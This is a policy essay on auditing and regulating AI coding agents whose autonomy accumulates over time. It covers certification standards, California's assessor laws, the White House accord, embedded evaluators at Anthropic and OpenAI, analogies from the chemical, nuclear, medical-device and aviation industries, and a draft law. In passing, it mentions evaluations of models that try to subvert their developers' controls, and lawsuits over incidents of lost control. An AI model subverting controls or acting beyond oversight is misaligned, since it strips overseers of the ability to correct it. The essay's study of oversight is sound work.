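AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is stricter about timing. The company links certification to insurance, and a certified agent needs outside tests at least every three months. If an agent became dangerous, a good tester could discover that without a reference version to compare it with. But an agent could get slightly riskier every quarter and keep passing, and no test would compare it with the version from two years earlier.

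### California's two laws on assessors

On 9 September 2026 California adopted two laws about the people who assess AI. One of them, SB 813, provides for independent verification organisations, auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an assessor may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency also has to consider whether the assessor can reach its conclusions without the company controlling them. Developers don't have to hire an assessor, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary.

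Lawmakers removed the strongest incentive to take part. Under an early draft, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts in injury cases would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person rebutted that presumption. In the final law, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore gain less from an audit, but victims are better off if the audit was poor. Under the draft, a lax certificate would have given developers the same protection as a strict one, probably at a lower price.

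The early draft also listed model autonomy among the risks that certifying bodies had to address. The enacted law lists no particular risks and doesn't mention accumulated change, but it refers to systems "in operation", so assessors can look at a product as well as the model inside it.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors' conduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit. Auditors can't take on an audit if they have an interest that would impair their independence, and they can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have ruled out such jobs for twelve months after the audit. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry.

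SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it would not cover an audit of a voluntary autonomy review. Both laws are also slow for this purpose. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, and an agent that gains five increments a year will gain ten more before the registry has to open. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards audit requirements.

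### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The text fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

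In the accord, each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls, during training and in use, and to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the controls work. Both report to an independent board committee, which makes sure the problems they find get fixed. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

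The accord's biggest gap is that it doesn't clearly define the auditor's task. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or single test method, although the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is fair, although she runs an assessment firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

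A coding agent could pass this kind of audit even after its autonomy had grown too much. In month 12 of the invented example, an auditor might find that the controls for sorting changes by risk and undoing bad merges both work as the company intended. The company removed human code review on purpose, so no control has failed. Only a comparison with the January version would show that the review had been removed.

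| Instrument | Whom it binds | Duty to reassess the present system | Duty to compare it with a fixed earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that want the certificate | At planned intervals and after significant changes | No |
| NIST's work on agents | Nobody | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Nobody | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | Companies that want the certificate | Tests at least every three months | No |
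| SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | No | No |
| AB 1405 | Auditors who do covered audits, from 2029 | No | No |
| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | Monitoring and outside checks, with no set interval | No |

The government has done little to enforce the accord so far. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, it has 120 days, or until the start of February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities. Most of the visible progress has come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both cite the accord in connection with their embedded evaluators.

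### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Before the accord, Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

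News reports differ on METR's access to customer data, which would matter for a coding agent. NDTV lists customer data and model architecture among the things METR can't see. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes customer data and some architecture details as subject to redaction. Without any customer data, evaluators can't tell how long people leave an agent alone or how many turn off its prompts. Anonymous totals would be enough to show this, and Anthropic already publishes some.

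Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report.

Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two have had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is better placed to refuse such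 business, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It also disclosed two security incidents. It believes no sensitive information was accessed, but such attacks give developers a legitimate reason to be careful about the access they give evaluators.

Outside reviewers are also limited by how many people they have. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get teams of resident examiners. He is right about auditing a whole company, but reviewing one coding agent is a much smaller job. Six people could plausibly compare two versions of the agent and check its live settings if they worked on nothing else.

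### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training.

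The terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the board committee that can halt a release. This right to report to the board would be valuable in a cumulative review, because the company's managers couldn't keep a bad result from the people who oversee them.

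Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

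Conversations with staff are probably the best way to discover an increase in AI autonomy that nobody recorded, but Apollo's terms make them hard to use. According to Apollo's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge.

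By December 2026, METR was working inside Anthropic and OpenAI's pilots were just beginning. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027. OpenAI's assessors focus on models in training and internal use, so a feature such as Auto-review is mostly outside their work. METR may publish on Anthropic's safety practices in general, which could include how the company adds up a product's autonomy, but neither has announced such an assessment.

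### Responsible Care: a standard without penalties

Industries with a longer history of self-regulation offer better evidence on whether outside standards change behaviour. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow codes on matters such as pollution and process safety, and for the first decade they reported their own progress without compulsory outside audits.

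Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 chemical facilities owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions that companies had to report to the federal government by toxicity, then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to belong to the programme. Once it was running, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

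Members and non-members may have differed in other ways, but Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later adjusted for which companies chose to join and also found that the programme failed to reduce pollution. In a companion study, however, they found that it reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two thirds. A plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas much of the damage from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary standard for coding agents would do more to prevent wrecked databases, which drive away the developer's customers, than to prevent leaks of strangers' personal data.

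Researchers could detect the failure on pollution only because the law made every large facility report its emissions, whether or not it had joined. Nobody has comparable figures for coding agents, so a badge for reviewed agents could attract the companies with the most to hide without outsiders noticing.

### INPO: grades in front of rivals

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every nuclear utility joined. INPO sent teams of inspectors, including engineers from other utilities, into each plant every year or two. It graded the plants and revealed the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among colleagues who knew its grade. The industry's insurer also took INPO's ratings into account. Joseph Rees studied INPO through interviews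 and documents for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly reactors run, fell from an average of more than seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The decline can't be credited to INPO alone, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years, operators gained experience, and Rees had no group of plants outside INPO for comparison.

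His account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure alone. INPO criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered it to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that senior management was at fault, and the chairman and the president both left within months. Peer pressure worked only after the regulator had cut off the plant's income and the directors needed a way to get it back.

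### Whether AI developers share these conditions

AI developers lack most of what made INPO effective. Nuclear utilities mostly served their own regions, so a plant that closed for repairs didn't lose its customers to a neighbour, and managers could share their methods freely. The utilities also believed that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States. Coding-agent companies are closer to the chemical companies in that they compete for the same customers and may even benefit from a rival's accident.

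Penalties are also weak. A developer that breaks the White House accord risks embarrassment, and one that abandons ISO/IEC 42001 loses a certificate. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the penalty had to exceed 4 if an inspector caught only half of the skipped reviews. Lost contracts could be a large enough penalty for a developer whose customers insist on a certificate, but probably not for one that sells mainly to individual programmers.

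Regulators are more active than they were a year ago. The FTC is investigating AI developers, and in November California sued OpenAI over what the state describes as 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These cases give companies a reason to bring in outsiders, but they come after the harm. No US agency licenses coding agents or routinely inspects them, so a developer with a bad review faces nothing like the commission's shutdown order.

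Letting rivals know how they compare is easier to arrange. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it may soon know how both companies work. With the companies' permission, it could tell the board committees of all participating developers how each one's reviews compare, without sharing product plans or code. The chief executive of the lowest-ranked company would then have to explain the result to directors who had seen the other companies' results.

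## Requiring the review by law

Nuclear operators took INPO's criticism most seriously after a regulator closed one of their plants. A law can back a cumulative autonomy review with a penalty of that kind for every seller at once. In the worked example, that is enough to make the autonomy cap profitable.

As of December 2026, no legislature appears to have required such a review. The laws in force mostly concern catastrophic risks from new models, and only a few of their provisions cover changes a company makes to a product without changing its model.

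### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer that signs the Code of Practice must write a Model Report before release and update it if there is reason to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to additional tools and a material change in how products use the model. If the developer is making the change itself, it must finish the update before making the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed.

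This rule comes closest to a cumulative autonomy review of any now in force. If the hypothetical coding agent ran on such a model, website access in month 9 would count as a new tool, and the developer would have to consider it alongside the test runs and file edits in the next six-monthly report. But the report concerns large-scale harm, so a developer could truthfully write that automatic merges don't make a biological attack more likely, and leave out the wrecked databases. The developer also doesn't have to keep the January version for comparison.

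The AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring or critical infrastructure. Once the rules for these systems apply, the provider must repeat its conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The first assessment is thus a fixed reference point, which is rare in AI law. However, the definition doesn't require providers to add up small changes, and an ordinary coding agent isn't on the high-risk list.

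California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a risk assessment with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and their own framework explains how they decide what is substantial. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The yearly review covers the framework, so a company could complete it without adding up everything its agent is allowed to do.

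New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. Anthropic wants rules that go further than both. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers also publish regular reports on their overall risk. These would cover accumulated change more naturally than a report on one new model does.

| Law | Companies covered | What triggers a fresh assessment | Changes around an unchanged model | Maximum penalty |
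|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (with the Code of Practice) | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | A weakened case for accepting the risk, and six months for the most capable models | Yes, if they affect large-scale risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses | A substantial modification | Yes | The same |
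| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | A new or substantially modified model, and about three months for internal use | Barely | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | As in California | A new or substantially modified model | Barely | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Both states also require incident reports, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but only for incidents far more serious than a lost database.

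Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Auditors check a company against written requirements, so they will find accumulated autonomy only if the law or the company's own framework requires the company to look for it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly build companies' safety frameworks into their reporting requirements. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria to find out what each one commits its company to. A law that relies on such a framework can enforce only the commitments the company chose to include.

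The rules for model developers also don't cover many companies that sell agents. A company that buys access to someone else's model and builds a coding agent around it hasn't trained a model, so the compute thresholds don't apply to it, even though it decides whether to switch on automatic merges.

### Medical devices and the moving reference point

American medical device makers have followed a rule on accumulated change for decades. Before changing a device that the FDA has cleared, a maker must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It does this by working through questions in FDA guidance about labelling, design and materials, comparing the changed device with the most recently cleared version. If the change is minor, the maker records its reasoning and starts selling the changed device. The FDA may not see that record until an inspector asks for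 it. If the change is significant, the maker applies for a new clearance, and the version the FDA clears becomes the reference for later changes.

A series of such comparisons can lead far from the original, as it did with one hip implant. The FDA clears a new device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which the agency may have cleared by comparison with a still older one. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR XL, made by DePuy, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Nobody had tested the implant in a clinical trial before it went on sale in the United States. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

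DePuy later agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle American patients' claims, and in 2016 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to submit full evidence of safety and effectiveness or stop selling them. Most of the 95 ancestors were separate products rather than successive versions of one, so the case tests the clearance system more than the guidance on modifications. But each comparison went back only one step, and nobody had to compare the last device with the first. Re-baselining has the same weakness, which a law on coding agents could prevent by requiring every third review to compare the agent with the original reference version.

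### Aircraft and the outdated description

Aviation regulators have to decide how far an old design can change before it must meet newer safety standards. Under the American rule, a manufacturer applying to change a certified aircraft must meet the standards in force on the application date, unless an exception covers the change. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether the change is significant, for example because it alters the aircraft's general configuration or undermines the assumptions behind its certificate. The agency must also consider all earlier relevant changes, so a manufacturer can't escape newer standards by splitting a redesign into small steps. Even when a change is significant, older standards can apply to unaffected parts of the aircraft, or where the newer ones would be impractical or add little safety.

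Boeing's 737 MAX went through this procedure. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and certified the MAX in 2017 under an amended version of the same certificate. The exceptions spared Boeing from installing a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. During development, Boeing also expanded MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. An early design could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees at high speed. Boeing later let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time, based on a reading from a single sensor. Some FAA engineers were still working from the 0.6-degree figure.

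MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. It recommended assessing how every change affects the whole aircraft. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to work with foreign regulators to re-examine its rule on changed aircraft, and strengthened manufacturers' duty to disclose safety-critical systems.

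The FAA already had a legal duty to assess changes together, but this did little good when its engineers knew about a change only from an outdated description. A reviewer who relies on a company's record of each increase in a coding agent's autonomy could also be working from outdated information, so the law should require reviewers to start from the agent's live settings.

### A draft duty for the coding agent

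The numbers in this draft are illustrative.

| Matter | Draft rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The law covers any seller of an agent that can change live software, once it has more than 1,000 business customers, whoever trained the model. | Compute thresholds miss companies that build on other developers' models. |
| Reference versions | The seller keeps a working copy of the agent from the day the law first applies, and of each version that later passes a review. | Without a working copy, nobody can repeat the comparison. |
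| Timing | The seller holds a review every year, and before any increment that removes a safeguard on which an earlier approval relied. | Increments accumulate even when the model doesn't change. |
| Comparison | The seller compares the present agent with the last version that passed, and every third year with the first. | The second comparison catches slow drift. |
| Evidence | Reviewers use live settings, real sessions and some test tasks that an outside assessor has written. | Company records can be out of date, and its tests too easy. |
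| Publication | The seller publishes a summary within 30 days and sends the regulator the full review. | Buyers and rivals can see whether the seller acted. |
| Failure | The seller withdraws permissions within 60 days until the agent passes. It can appeal to the regulator, but the permissions stay off meanwhile. | Holding the review is not enough if the seller can ignore it. |
| Late review | If the review is 60 days late, every permission added since the last one lapses. | The seller has a reason to finish on time. |
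| Penalty | The regulator can fine the seller up to $1 million per breach. | California has the same maximum. |
| Lifetime of the law | The law ends after five years unless the legislature renews it. | Legislators have to check whether it still fits the products. |

The invented company has 2,000 customers, so the law would cover it. Like the company's own charter, the law would have required a review before automatic merges launched.

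### Publication, a cap or automatic expiry

A legislature could impose a weaker duty, requiring companies only to hold the review and publish it. Publication would give the company in the worked example more reason to act on a failure, but if 6% of its customers leave when it removes automatic merges, ignoring the failure is still $200,000 a year cheaper. A $1 million fine for ignoring the failure would make acting on it cheaper, provided the regulator imposed the fine in more than one case in five. Publication makes that rate plausible, because the company itself has announced the failure.

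A cap set by a regulator removes the temptation, since no seller may offer automatic merges. It brings the company the most, at $800,000 a year, and prevents harm to outsiders. However, the regulator has to know where to set the limit. If it chooses badly, customers lose safe uses of the agent along with dangerous ones and can't get the safe ones from another supplier. A regulator may also need a year of consultation to lift the cap once the agent improves, while a company can lift its own in an afternoon.

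A legal cap can be made less rigid by limiting how fast autonomy grows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator overseeing a technology whose effects become known through larger-scale use and through waiting. It shows that an adaptive cap on the rate of increase gives the best guarantee in the worst case, whatever the learning process. Among the rules that give this guarantee, only this cap is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would not want to abandon it later. A regulator could, for example, let the permitted length of unattended work double every six months. The invented agent would then need two years to go from thirty minutes to eight hours, a jump the company made in one step in month 7. But the theory treats a technology as a single quantity, while an agent's autonomy also depends on its tools and on who checks its work.

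If the law made permissions expire automatically and every rival faced the same dates, the company would gain about $200,000 a year. The rule would work badly if a regulator had to approve each renewal. Under a six-month rule, forty companies with five permissions each would submit 400 applications a year. At five working days per application, that would occupy about nine full-time examiners, and safe permissions would lapse whenever the examiners fell behind. Longer intervals reduce the workload but let more autonomy build up between reviews. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework in which AI companies would need a federal charter and reapproval every ten years. An agent that gains five increments of autonomy a year would gain fifty between approvals.

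Because of these weaknesses, the draft uses expiry only as the consequence of a late review, which the seller can avoid by completing the review on time. A regulator's cap makes the most sense for a narrow class of actions where outsiders bear much of the harm, such as unreviewed changes to code that handles payments or personal data.

### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei gives what he calls an early outline of a law for frontier developers. He considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but thinks developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. His outline has five principles:

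1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use.
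3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, except probably for safety work.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without strong enough safeguards.

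According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and pharmaceuticals. He prefers thresholds to limits on computing power but proposes no values for the thresholds. He suggests CAISSI, an AI safety body within NIST, as a suitable agency. Under the second principle, a decision to block a model would have to follow a defined administrative process.

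The outline would do little about the coding agent. It ties risk assessments to new frontier models, but the hypothetical agent could gain all five increments of autonomy while running on an old model. The thresholds measure a model's capabilities, so they would not detect a change in its permissions, such as allowing automatic merges. Embedded evaluators might notice the change, but only at frontier developers. To cover accumulated autonomy, Congress would have to add a trigger based on time or on the removal of human checks.

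thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't know how anyone could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy, so it already has one document for the law and another for its own decisions. A prescribed comparison between two versions of an agent leaves less room for this than a general report, especially when an outsider writes some of the tests.

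Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar considers a slowdown insufficient and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

### Small developers and ageing rules

Any fixed compliance cost burdens small companies most. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued that inconsistent state rules could drive some small businesses out of the strictest states, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The usual reply is to exempt small companies, but the threshold has to be right. Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Hot Air's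 *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, claims that sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, when the frontier is now around 10^27. If so, the definition would cover models trained with 1% of the computing power of the leading ones.

The number of customers is a better threshold than computing power for deciding which sellers of coding agents the law should cover. The review charter would have cost a start-up with 200 customers half its margin, and the draft law exempts that start-up. The exemption leaves some risky agents unreviewed, but a small seller's agents also put fewer outsiders at risk.

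A threshold written into law also goes out of date. In June 2026 Amodei worried that early policy measures were at least a year behind AI's progress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised a proposed freeze on state laws by telling the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The remark applies equally to a statute that fixes how many hours an agent may work alone.

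Legislators can largely keep the law from becoming outdated by requiring companies to compare an AI agent with its earlier version and letting an agency set the numerical thresholds. The FDA's rule on changed devices works for both heart monitors and infusion pumps because it doesn't depend on the technology. The comparison requirement should likewise outlast any particular list of permissions.

### Foreign rivals and open-weight models

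President Trump has argued for lighter rules by warning that China will catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Hot Air argues that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American developers, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is just 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. The gap may be larger in practice than on the index, but it suggests that the United States could lose its lead during a long delay.

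Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he backs three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to block China's remote access to data centres and protect model weights from theft. If these measures widened the American lead, developers would have more time to be cautious. But this depends on the controls working, and critics expect China to find other computing power.

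The objection is much weaker for a product review. A law can cover every agent sold in a country, wherever its developer is based, just as the FDA's rules cover imported devices. A Chinese company that sold coding agents to American businesses would have to hold the same review as Ash, Birch and Cedar. The review also wouldn't delay anyone's research into more capable models.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with because an agent that a customer builds from one has no seller to regulate. According to Hot Air, some Chinese open-weight models cost as little as one thirtieth as much as American ones. The earlier formula, H(1 − sr), gives a rough estimate of how much harm a legal cap would still prevent. Suppose automatic merges do $900,000 of harm to outsiders, and after a ban a tenth of them continue in home-built agents that are three times as harmful. The ban still prevents $630,000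 of harm. It would fail to reduce total harm only if at least a third of the merges moved to such agents. Most businesses buy a finished coding agent to avoid building one, so a shift that large seems unlikely today, though it becomes easier to imagine as open models improve. The law could also apply to companies that run home-built agents on other people's data.

### The influence of incumbents

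Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Hot Air alleges that the outside auditors belong to the same network of funders and friends as Anthropic, and that requiring companies to use them would therefore give Anthropic influence over its rivals.

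The objection is a good reason to be careful about who writes the tests and chooses the assessors. If the regulator assigned assessors and collected their fees, no developer could reward a friendly one. If it also published the tests for free, a new company wouldn't have to buy them from an established competitor. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with the law, which gives up a protection that incumbents often seek from regulation.

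The technology industry also lobbies against regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, based on its own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. A legislature that rejected every rule an AI company supported would often end up with the rules that other technology companies prefer.

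### Congress and the White House

None of the main federal bills would require a cumulative autonomy review. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original text would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that the revised version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

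The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. A cumulative review is also meant to find problems earlier than a shutdown order, which comes after something has gone wrong.

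Other proposals are less advanced. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), dated 19 November, presents only an outline. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the kill switch bill, is drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

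Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to change the prospects for AI rules. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, but an override would need eleven, along with about thirty Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks winning the four Republican senators is probably achievable, but that an override would be very hard without weakening the bill. He cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. Crowell & Moring (2026),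 in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The White House has resisted state laws too. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a proposed FTC statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. EPIC replies that neither the president nor the FTC can override state AI laws, and Congress hasn't passed a statute that does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

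Federal pressure can stop a state bill even when it has no legal force. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that Fiefia's bill on frontier AI was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the state senate. Fiefia has since won a seat there and plans to bring the bill back in 2027. A state could try a cumulative autonomy review by adding one to a similar bill. If Congress then adopted Trahan's revised approach, a stricter state law would remain in force, but under the original FRONTIER Act a developer could argue that federal law had overridden it.
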